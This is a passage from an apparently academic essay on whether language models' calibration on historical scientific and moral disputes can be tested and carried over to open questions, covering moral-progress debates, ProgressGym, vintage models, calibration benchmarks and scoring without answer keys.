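$$v_{t+1} = v_t + k\,(v^* - v_t) + \text{chance}.$$

In a random walk $k$ is zero, so only chance moves the value. Suppose instead that $k$ is 0.25 and the correct value is 0.8. A society at −0.6 will on average move up by 0.35 in the next period, and one at 0.7 by only 0.025. A society that overshoots to 1.0 will tend to come back. Evidence for an arc would therefore be that societies approach the same value from different starting points, then stay near it or soon return. Under a random walk, societies would not tend to stay near or return to any particular value, and trends would be temporary and go in both directions.

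Checking this would take a survey of moral values in many cultures over centuries or millennia, which Schwitzgebel accepts would be hard to do well. A trend of two hundred years in one part of the world is not enough, because values that change at random can still drift in one direction within a culture for that long. The history of particular issues is mixed. Ancient Greeks were more accepting of homosexuality than later Christian societies, and acceptance has since risen again in many countries. Slavery had nearly disappeared from England by the late Middle Ages, yet the English later built slave economies across the Atlantic. The arc theory allows for setbacks, but if it allows for enough of them, no historical record could be evidence against it.

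### Convergence on liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the evidence already favours a moral arc. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* defends *moral realism*, which here means the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and that people can know some of them. Societies worldwide have moved towards liberal values, in the broad sense of treating people as equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence. Slavery is now illegal in every country. About half of all countries are democracies, whereas in 1800 none was by modern standards. The European murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

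Huemer argues that rival explanations fail. The change was too fast for genetic evolution, since racists did not start having fewer children in the 1960s. Cultural change alone doesn't explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction on so many issues. Separate explanations for each issue would make the overall pattern a coincidence. Astronomers from different cultures came to agree because they were learning about the same world, and Huemer thinks moral convergence has a similar cause. Liberal values also oppose the biases that genes and culture would be expected to produce, such as favouring one's own group.

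This is a reply to the circularity objection because a sceptic can observe convergence without assuming that the later view is right. The strength of the reply depends on how many of the changes were independent. Huemer lists nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. If each were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving in the same direction would be $2 \times (1/2)^9$, or 0.4 percent. But campaigns against slavery and racism influenced each other, and decolonisation helped to spread democracy. Societies also copied and pressured one another, as when Britain used its navy against other countries' slave traders. If the nine changes amount to three independent ones, the chance is 25 percent.

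Even a trend that is clearly not random may have nothing to do with truth. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, thinks wealth better explains the trend. One of the two main ways in which national values differ is closely correlated with average income. Countries move along this scale as they get richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a sudden jump in values. Huemer objects to such explanations because aristocrats were rich and secure but not at all liberal. Hanson answers that a pattern across societies need not hold within them. For example, people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even when rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number.

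Hanson is also suspicious of how steady the trend is. A rational person can't expect their own credence in a claim to rise, because if they foresaw the rise, they would have raised it already. Rational learning should therefore look like a random walk. This is nearly the reverse of Schwitzgebel's test, where a random walk is the sign that nobody is learning.

The two ideas are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.5 gets evidence that points the right way 80 percent of the time. Their credence will move to 0.8 or 0.2, and on average it stays at 0.5. But if the claim is true, it will move to 0.8 four times out of five, for an average of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. People looking back on a true belief should therefore see some upward drift, even among perfectly rational learners. Hanson's point counts only against a trend smoother than this process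 would produce, and Huemer claims only that past societies slowly overcame some of their biases, not that they were rational.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that since moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to truth, a realist needs a further argument that they converged for the right reasons. Huemer offers fairly good evidence that moral change is not a pure random walk, but much weaker evidence that the values at the end of the trend are correct. In a backtest, a model could therefore score well at predicting later opinion just by forecasting economic growth.

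The test is still useful to an *anti-realist*, who denies that there are moral facts of this kind. *Moral Teleology*, for instance, defends the idea of moral progress while arguing that realism can't account for it. If moral claims are neither true nor false, nobody can compute a Brier score for them, but an anti-realist can still score forecasts of later opinion. A model in 1750 that gave a 99 percent probability to slavery remaining accepted would have been overconfident on any theory of ethics. An anti-realist can also ask which of their own views would survive more information and criticism.

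### Agreement that did not last

Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, shows that the later view can itself be temporary. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty American states eventually had one. Officials sterilised some 60,000 people under these laws. Supporters included leading biologists, conservatives and socialists. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes. Support collapsed after the Second World War, though some states continued the practice for decades.

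A tester in 1935 might have asked a model limited to the text of 1900 whether the state may sterilise people to improve the population. If the label had been the opinion of scientists and courts at the time, a model with a credence of 0.1 in "yes" would have had a poor Brier score of 0.81. With today's label, it would score 0.01. The 1935 tester would have had the same reasons to trust the label as a tester has now. The view was recent, educated people held it, and it had replaced an older one.

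Requiring 95 percent agreement, as in science, would have kept compulsory sterilisation from counting as settled. In a Fortune poll of 1937, only about two-thirds of Americans favoured it for people then called mental defectives, and the Catholic Church had condemned it in 1930. But the requirement would also exclude many changes that people now regard as clear progress. According to Gallup, American approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021, which just misses the threshold. The result also depends on who is counted. Agreement was much broader among geneticists than among the public, and nobody polled the patients in state institutions.

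Eugenics also combined factual and moral claims. Many supporters believed a single inherited defect caused "feeble-mindedness", which was false. They also believed the state was entitled to sterilise people against their will. Somebody could correct the first belief and keep the second, so a tester should ask about each claim separately, as with Wegener's theory. A model that rejected sterilisation in 1925 because it doubted the genetics would deserve credit for its biology, but its answer would be weak evidence of its moral judgement.

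Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. Eugenics looks like one, since for about forty years some of the richest and most democratic countries became more willing to use coercion. A moral realist can call this a detour, but people in 1925 couldn't tell that it was one, and people today can't be sure which of their own recent moral changes are detours.

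### Whether better reasoning would have helped

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on slavery suggests that aiming at reflective opinion would be a less reliable way to avoid these problems than it sounds. Under this approach, the model would start from the beliefs of the time, apply good methods of moral reasoning and report its conclusions.

*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) examines the arguments of white American abolitionists and finds that the methods philosophers usually recommend did little to correct pro-slavery bias. One method is to appeal to an abstract principle, such as the Golden Rule. Slaveholders accepted the rule but disputed what it required. They could say that a master should treat a slave as he would wish to be treated *if he were a slave*, which meant kindly. Asking slaveholders to imagine changing places failed for similar reasons.

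Another method is *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. This method did not clearly favour the abolitionists either. Many of them shared premises with their opponents, including a belief in white superiority and respect for the authority of the Bible, which regulates slavery without forbidding it, and a defender of slavery could build a consistent set of beliefs on those premises.

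In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people test moral principles by living under them, and that these "experiments in living" correct such biases better when everyone affected helps to set them up and interpret the results. After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour. Freed people contested the terms, and their resistance was critical in shaping what free labour came to mean.

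The argument rests heavily on one case. Slavery ended differently in the British Empire, where a mass petition campaign preceded abolition, although slave revolts also played a part. Moral arguments may also have persuaded undecided people even if slaveholders ignored them. If bias could be corrected only when its victims can take part in the argument, there would be little hope of correcting bias against animals or small children, yet many countries now have laws to protect both. Anderson's evidence makes it doubtful that reflection alone would have been enough, but it doesn't show that reflection was useless.

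If Anderson is even partly right, more reasoning may not help a model trained on the texts of a slaveholding society. Those texts would include many sermons and treatises by slaveholders but comparatively little by enslaved people, and many Southern states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to write. Reasoning further to make the texts consistent could make the model more confident in a pro-slavery view. That view would be a good estimate of what educated white readers concluded after reflection, but it would be morally wrong.

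Bias can also enter a model's moral reasoning through its factual claims. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes two small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype, and the larger one wrote in the style of a population study with invented statistics. It gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. With a neutral opening, the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice. These are single samples from a prompt that invited prejudice, but a model that invents evidence for a prejudice can't correct that prejudice by reasoning carefully from the evidence it invented.

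A tester could use a vintage model to test Anderson's claim. They could give a model with a cutoff of 1840 some philosophical arguments against slavery, record its credence that slavery is wrong, and then repeat the test with first-hand accounts by people who had escaped slavery. If the accounts moved the credence much more than the arguments did, that would fit Anderson's view, at least for a reader formed by texts from before 1840. The test wouldn't need modern opinion as the label, because it would measure only what persuades such a model.

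### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious attempt to test models on moral change in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that can learn from how values have changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to make 18 historical models, a small and a large one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first.

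Qiu and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and trained it further on each century's writing, so these are not vintage models. The thirteenth-century model had learned about the abolition of slavery before it was trained on thirteenth-century writing. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model to clean up the text and put older language into modern English.

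To measure a model's values, Qiu and colleagues ask it thousands of questions, such as whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. They combine the answers into a list of 19 numbers covering moral rules, values and worldviews. The historical models stand in for people of their centuries in three tasks:

- **PG-Follow:** an AI system sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to keep up with them.
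- **PG-Predict:** the system sees the same preferences but gets credit for resembling later centuries as well.
- **PG-Coevolve:** the system's answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on whether their values still develop as they did in history.

All three compare lists of values by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists are in the same proportions. At each step, PG-Predict gives the system's values one score per century. Each score is their highest similarity to the values of that century or any later one, so resembling the last century counts towards every score. A perfect total is 45.

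Qiu and colleagues trained the system either on the current century's preferences or on a later century's preferences, extrapolated from past ones. If people preferred answer B in one century and answer A in the next, a straight-line extrapolation makes the preference for A three times as strong in the century after that. They combined each approach with two standard training methods. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and DPO uses the preferences directly.

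| PG-Predict score, out of 45 | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Current values, continuing from the last century's system | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Current values, starting afresh each century | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Simple extrapolation, continuing | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Simple extrapolation, afresh | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| More complex extrapolation, continuing | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| More complex extrapolation, afresh | 29.5 | 29.8 |

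A method that makes no predictions scored best on the prediction task. With DPO, more complex extrapolation gave worse results, though the differences are small. The very low scores with RLHF may be due to training that damaged the system, since a round with no usable answers counted as zero. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

The measure may be part of the reason. None of the 19 numbers is negative, so even quite different values can have a high cosine similarity. A model that scores 0.6 on one value and 0.4 on another has a similarity of 0.92 to a model with the two scores reversed, although they rank the two values in opposite order. Qiu and colleagues also found that some of their historical models' basic moral values barely differed between centuries, which would make copying the present a good forecast of the future. They acknowledge that the models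 reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

The circularity objection also applies to ProgressGym. It doesn't assume which direction is progress, but it scores a system by how close it comes to later values, so whatever came later counts as better. It also doesn't measure calibration, because no system states how likely a moral view is to last. Qiu and colleagues point out that much moral progress seems to have come from new concepts, which extrapolating old trends can't supply.

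They have since made a second set of historical models. More recent work covers shorter periods, for which real surveys exist. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to reconstruct past answers to an international survey. One prompt asks for the probability that an adult in Argentina in 2017 would choose each point on a ten-point scale for whether homosexuality is justifiable. Models were accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about change over time. A current model may therefore misjudge what people used to think, even when its training data describes their views, which would make it a poor starting point for simulating how they would have reflected. A tester could also use this format for forecasts, by asking for the probability of each answer in a future survey and scoring the probabilities when the results appear.

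### Predicting changes of opinion from arguments

One theory of moral change has done better, at least in the United States. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) divide the arguments people give for moral positions into those that appeal to harm or fairness and those that appeal to authority, loyalty or purity. Liberals mainly accept the first kind, while conservatives accept both. Arguments about harm and fairness can therefore persuade nearly everyone, so the positions they support should gain ground among both liberals and conservatives.

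For each issue, the researchers measured how much better harm and fairness arguments fit one position than its opposite. If 60 percent of raters thought such arguments supported allowing something and 25 percent thought they supported banning it, allowing it would have a 35-point advantage. The researchers compared these advantages with 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. As the theory predicts, the favoured positions became more popular, and those with larger advantages gained faster.

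The researchers were explaining existing polls from one country, during a period when opinion was becoming more liberal. A forecaster who always predicted a liberal shift would also have got most of the directions right, so the link with speed is the more impressive result. A later study by the same group found that people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil largely agree about which arguments fit which positions. This makes it more plausible that the method could work elsewhere, but the study didn't test whether opinion in those countries changes as predicted.

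A language model could rate the arguments itself and forecast moral opinion without any moral views of its own. A realist might say that harm and fairness arguments win because they are good arguments, while an anti-realist might say they win because more people happen to respond to them. The polls fit both explanations. The theory might also have had trouble with eugenics, whose supporters claimed to be preventing suffering. This seemed to count as a harm argument only because they were wrong about heredity, so rating it in 1910 and again in 1950 could have led to opposite forecasts.

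### Talkie's moral verdicts

No published test appears to score a vintage model's credences on moral questions. The closest is an experiment by Yakura and colleagues that used twelve adapted survey questions on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, spanking, interracial marriage and women in high political office. Talkie and GPT-5.5 each answered every question 25 times and took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. The questions are not a representative sample of moral topics, because the researchers chose contested ones and partly favoured those on which opinion had changed most.

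Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's verdicts on eight of the questions with the earliest available polls, and the verdicts matched the polls on five. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36 percent of the time, so this is hardly evidence that talkie represents the opinion of its period. The polls date from 1936 or later, after talkie's training text ends.

Counting talkie's 25 answers is a poor substitute for asking for its credence, since the count may only reflect how common each view was among writers of the time. GPT-5.5 is hard to score because in 94 of 300 early attempts it commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers had to restrict it to two verdicts. A model that doesn't take sides on a moral question may be well calibrated or may only have learned to avoid controversy, and forcing it to answer doesn't show which.

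The question on interracial marriage, one of the twelve, would work well in a proper test. Talkie's completion was that such marriage is "unsuccessful" because differences of race prevent harmony. A tester could ask talkie's base model how likely it is that most Americans will approve of such marriages by 2000, and separately how likely it is that such marriages are morally wrong. The tester could score the forecast against Gallup's polls, which showed majority approval by the late 1990s, but could use them to score the moral answer only after deciding that the later majority was right.

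## Whether results on settled questions carry over to open ones

Suppose a model has done well on a carefully made backtest. It was right on about 80 percent of the old disputes on which it stated 80 percent confidence, and no later information leaked in. A user then asks whether insects feel pain, and the model answers yes with 80 percent confidence. The track record supports that figure only if the transfer assumption holds, which means that for any stated confidence $c$,

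$$P(\text{right} \mid c, \text{settled}) = P(\text{right} \mid c, \text{open}).$$

"Right" here means true, whether or not anybody ever finds out. A backtest estimates only the left side.

A model's calibration can easily differ between settled and open questions, because it depends on the questions as well as the model. Users rarely have calibration figures for any set of questions. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent model releases. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

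### How a dispute gets into the test

A tester can include an old dispute only if somebody found evidence strong enough to end it and somebody later remembered it. Both conditions can make the tester's list unrepresentative.

Geologists could settle continental drift because ships could tow magnetometers across the ocean, but no comparable instrument exists for insect pain. If the evidence on a question already favors the correct answer, researchers will tend to settle it sooner, and a model that weighs that evidence will tend to be right. Accuracy on settled questions would then overstate accuracy on open ones. It can also understate it, because some questions were settled by a discovery that contradicted nearly everything known before, as with parity in 1956, and a sensible model would have got those wrong.

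Testers' preference for famous reversals has a more predictable effect. Let $r_1$ be the share of vindicated dissenting claims that reach the test, and $r_0$ the share of rejected ones. Then

$$\text{odds that a dissenter in the test was right} = \text{odds in the period} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

Suppose a period had 1,000 dissenting claims, of which 50 were later accepted. A tester finds 45 of those 50 but only 19 of the 950 failures. The odds that a dissenting claim was right were 1 to 19 in the period. The ratio of the rates at which the tester finds successes and failures, $r_1/r_0$, is 0.90/0.02, or 45, so the odds in the test are 45 to 19. Dissenters are therefore right in about 70 percent of the test cases, compared with 5 percent of all cases in the period.

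| Credence given to every dissenting claim | Brier score on the 64 claims in the test | Brier score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The model that favours dissent scores far better than its rival on the test, with a calibration error of almost zero, but is about ten times worse on the full set. Unlike logical leakage, this bias can occur without the model detecting that it is being tested. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of several models will pick the one that favours dissent.

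### What the score implies without the assumption

The economist Charles Manski developed a way of working out what incomplete data imply when nothing is known about the missing cases. Suppose 40 percent of a period's contested questions have been settled, and the model was right on 80 percent of those. If its unknown accuracy on the open questions is $a$, its accuracy on all of them is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times a.$$

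Since $a$ could be anything from 0 to 1, overall accuracy lies somewhere between 32 and 92 percent. These *Manski bounds* don't narrow as the tester adds questions, because their width depends on the share of questions still open, not on sampling error. If 90 percent of the questions had been settled, the bounds would be 72 and 82 percent. The bounds on accuracy for the open questions alone are always 0 and 100 percent.

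Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how much open questions differ from settled ones. Odds are a convenient way to state it. An accuracy of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right. If the odds are half as good on open questions, they are 2 to 1, or an accuracy of 67 percent. If they are a quarter as good, they are 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

| Odds of being right on open questions, compared with settled ones | Accuracy on open questions | Accuracy on all questions | Share of the model's right answers that have been settled | Share of its wrong answers that have been settled |
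|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Half as good | 67% | 72% | 44% | 29% |
| A quarter as good | 50% | 62% | 52% | 21% |

The last two columns show how strong the selection would have to be. The odds would halve if 44 percent of the model's right answers were settled and 29 percent of its wrong ones were. A moderate difference like that seems quite possible for a model that relies on the same evidence researchers use. The odds would fall to even if right answers settled about two and a half times as often as wrong ones, which is a stronger claim but not an absurd one.

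### Harder questions

Open questions are also likely to be harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found that they were on average 88 percent confident and 79 percent accurate. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests but underconfident on science trivia.

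Those two sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one that varies only difficulty. In *LifeEval*, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age and must estimate the age at which that person will die, along with the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2 percent, while the real figure was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year margin, the stated probability averaged 80.5 percent, while the real figure was 92.0 percent. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. The usual explanation is that confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does.

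This is a direct reason to expect the transfer assumption to fail. A model could be calibrated on disputes that closed within a decade and badly overconfident on those that remain open. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, where each 10-point rise in difficulty added about 2 points of overconfidence, compared with about 7 in the other models. Newer reasoning models may do better still. But guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within twenty, while the difficulty of a question about dark matter is not obvious.

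### Whether calibration carries across subjects

If calibration carried over reliably from sport to economics to chemistry, it would be easier to believe that it also carries over from settled questions to open ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test that uses questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after every model's knowledge cutoff.

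| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, by between 4 and 16 points on average. Nel also reports expected calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude to 0.40 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. Those errors look distorted for every model except Claude. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a figure below 50 percent only once. It was evidently stating confidence in its own answer, so the scoring counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The figures in the table are unaffected because they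 use confidence in whichever answer the model favoured.

Nel breaks down the results by subject for Claude Opus 4.5. It was right on 79 percent of 47 entertainment questions and 36 percent of 11 cryptocurrency questions. With only 11 questions, chance could move that second figure by nearly 30 points either way. Low accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. Claude's Brier score on cryptocurrency was 0.24, about what it would get by always saying 50 percent, so it can't have been very sure of its answers there. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.36, on 19 questions about whether public figures would mention certain things, and a score that high requires some confident mistakes. Only one question was about science and technology. KalshiBench therefore shows that these models were overconfident about current events, but it provides almost no evidence about scientific disputes.

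Frontier models were instead systematically underconfident in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which gave models scientific evidence and asked how likely it made a claim. They still did better than chance at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. A user who lowered every stated confidence because of the KalshiBench results would have made these judgements worse.

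Testers often try to fix such errors with a *recalibration map*. If a model is right 75 percent of the time when it says 90 percent, the map turns 90 into 75. Testers who fit a map on old disputes and apply it to today's open questions are relying on the transfer assumption. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well maps fitted in one area work in another. They had thirteen models judge answers in eight areas, including maths, computer code, reading and summaries, and ran 1,176 of these tests.

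In the main set of 448 transfers, a common two-parameter map made the Brier score worse 34 percent of the time, and a simpler one-parameter map did so 13 percent of the time. Most maps helped, but the small models in that set started out very badly calibrated and had plenty of room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model, had better raw probabilities, and two-parameter maps borrowed from other areas made its Brier score worse by 0.052 on average. A map fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new area improved the score by the same amount. The exact figures are uncertain with only 40 questions per area, but a few labels from the right area clearly helped a lot, and open questions can't provide even 16.

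Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can correct for this without further assumptions. A model's answers to one type of open question could be right 25 percent of the time in one possible world and 75 percent in another, even though the settled questions, the open questions and the model's answers look identical in both. Any method must therefore give the same corrected confidence in both worlds, which will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

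Other studies give mixed results, and similarity between tasks seems to explain much of the difference. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that maps for AI agents often transferred reasonably well, especially between benchmarks that need similar reasoning. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence signals read from inside a model did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. But *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a map fitted on any one of three datasets improved results on the other two.

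Carrying results over from easier to harder questions, the direction that matters here, has worked in one case and failed in another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted calibration maps on school maths problems, which improved calibration on a harder set, while maps fitted on the harder set generally worsened calibration on the easier one. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used easy questions to set the minimum confidence at which a model may answer. On hard questions, the same threshold gave an error risk of 0.233, well above the limit the researchers had set.

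All of these studies needed an answer key for both sets of questions to measure calibration. They show that calibration sometimes holds when the subject or difficulty changes, but none of them tests whether it holds when the questions change from ones people could answer to ones they couldn't. A model's ranking of its answers may hold up better than its probabilities. On the hundred conjectures, the model's stated chances were far too high but still helped to pick out the problems it could solve.

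### Four repairs

**A tester can use a list made at the time.** In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. A tester who takes all 23 can't leave out the ones that became boring, and can report how many have been settled, how many are still open and how many were too vague to settle. That count gives the share of problems settled, which is needed to calculate the Manski bounds. But the list doesn't help score the problems that are still open. It also reflects one eminent person's view of what was important. Such a list would probably leave out fringe claims, so a test based on it wouldn't show how a model handles them.

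**Reweight by type of question.** Suppose three-quarters of the settled questions concern measurements, on which the model is right 85 percent of the time, and a quarter concern causes, on which it is right 65 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. If the proportions are reversed among open questions, the tester should count each question about causes three times and each question about measurements one-third of a time, which gives

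$$0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.65 = 0.70.$$

The result is also less precise. With 100 settled questions, these weights leave only as much information as about 43 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting gives the right answer if the model is equally reliable on settled and open questions of the same type, and if every type of open question has settled examples. Afrin and Shihab built artificial data that met both conditions, and reweighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using perfect weights. Reweighting changed nothing on their real tasks. A simple program could tell from the wording which area nearly every question came from, so there was no usable overlap between areas. Settled and open disputes may overlap just as little. For example, no settled dispute about consciousness could stand in for the question of whether insects feel pain.

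Evaluators can check whether a model's accuracy falls with the time a question took to settle. Survey researchers sometimes treat people who reply only after several reminders as a guide to those who never reply, and questions that took a long time to settle could similarly be a guide to those still open. If a model was right on 88 percent of questions that settled within ten years, 80 percent of those that took ten to thirty, and 72 percent of those that took longer, its accuracy on open questions is probably below 72 percent. It would be reassuring if accuracy were about the same in all three groups.

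With 100 questions in each group, a fall from 88 to 72 percent would probably not be due to chance, but a fall from 88 to 80 could be. The time a question takes to settle is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty, since some questions stay open only until the right equipment is available. And questions that will never be settled may differ in kind from those that settle slowly, in which case we could infer little about them from the trend.

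A tester could fit a recalibration map on disputes that were contested in 1900, then apply it to disputes that were contested in 1930. If the map makes the later scores worse, there is little reason to use it on the disputes of 2026. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) ran a similar test over a much shorter period, using 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. Standard maps made calibration worse on these questions, while the paper's own method did not. The new questions also came from a different website, so the later date may not be the only reason the standard maps failed.

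A test should cover more than one pair of eras. Paleka and colleagues recommend several test periods, each with its own starting date, because a single event can decide many answers at once. A forecaster whose predictions all assume that one candidate will win an election can rank first in political forecasting by luck. Similarly, a model that happened to favour quantum mechanics could get dozens of physics disputes from the 1920s right for that one reason.

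Testing across eras comes closest to checking whether results on settled questions carry over to open ones, because the later disputes were still open when the earlier ones had been settled. It still leaves out disputes that have never been settled.

### How many questions it takes

To measure an accuracy of about 80 percent to within 5 points, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a tester needs

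$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

independent questions. Questions from the same dispute count for less, like the justices' votes in a single case. If they come in clusters of $m$ and the correlation between a model's successes within a cluster is $\rho$, the number needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the tester needs about 910 questions from 91 disputes. That covers one level of confidence. Checking whether 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent each mean what they say takes several times as many.

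It is doubtful whether enough real controversies exist. The study of overruled Supreme Court precedents had 236 decisions, and the one that linked moral arguments to American polls had 74 issues. Mathematics has more, with 722 manuscripts from OpenAI in a single day. Nobody appears to have published a count for science. As a rough guess, suppose historians could document ten settled disputes in each of 50 disciplines, and each dispute yielded four separate claims, as continental drift does. That would make 2,000 questions. With the same correlation of 0.3, they would give as much information as about 1,050 independent questions, enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points. Each discipline would have the equivalent of 21 independent questions, for a margin of 17 points. A tester could therefore check a model's calibration on past science as a whole, but not on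 a single discipline such as geology.

Dividing the set by era, by type or by time to settle also leaves fewer questions in each group. These fixes all draw on the same small set of disputes, so a tester can't carry out all of them well.

### Scoring without an answer key

Testers can apply consistency checks directly to open questions, so in that respect the checks avoid the problem of carrying results over from settled ones. The checks detect credences that can't all be right. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial. By those credences, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true is worth 70 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is false is worth 50 cents. A trader who sells the model both tickets at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whether the claim is true or false. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this guaranteed profit as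 one measure of inconsistency. Across a range of forecasters, results on some checks correlated strongly with Brier scores on questions that later resolved, so the paper proposes using the checks for distant questions that nobody can score yet.

A related check uses the *law of total probability*. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.5 that insects have a certain brain structure, 0.8 that they feel pain if they have it, and 0.2 that they feel pain if they don't. Together these imply a credence of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$ that insects feel pain. If the model's direct answer is 0.8, at least one of its four answers must be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this check to several frontier models on questions with known answers. In every model, the average error of the direct answers was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large where the credences clashed badly as where they nearly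 agreed.

Inconsistency is a useful warning that a model's confidence is unreliable, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the model is right. If one model gives 0.9 to continental drift and 0.1 to its denial, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, both are consistent, since each pair adds up to 1. The link between consistency and accuracy also comes from questions with known answers, so relying on it for open questions requires a separate assumption that it holds for them too.

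Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts without an answer key. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to look for the truth. But if three forecasters win a prize only when they agree, they can also win by all answering zero without doing any research. Karger and colleagues argue that a single forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this, provided the others believe that careful work would lead them all to the same answer.

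One study tested scoring forecasts by their closeness to an expert panel's, using questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. A random third competed for bonuses based on accuracy, another third competed for bonuses based on closeness to the panel, and the rest knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for those scored on accuracy, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, those scored against the panel did slightly but significantly worse than those scored on accuracy.

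The panel had 17 proven forecasters who were themselves competing on accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that scoring people against this panel is closer to scoring them against a good proxy than to reciprocal scoring. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when every forecaster is scored only against other forecasters. A second study used the full method to rank Covid policies by the deaths they would prevent, but nobody can observe the results of policies that governments didn't adopt.

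Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about human survival in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. It looks less promising for AI models. Karger and colleagues worry that forecasters will hold back private information, but they reply that if each of 50 team members has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that everyone misses it is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. Fifty copies of one model are not independent, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They could agree closely because they share a mistake, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for agreeing.

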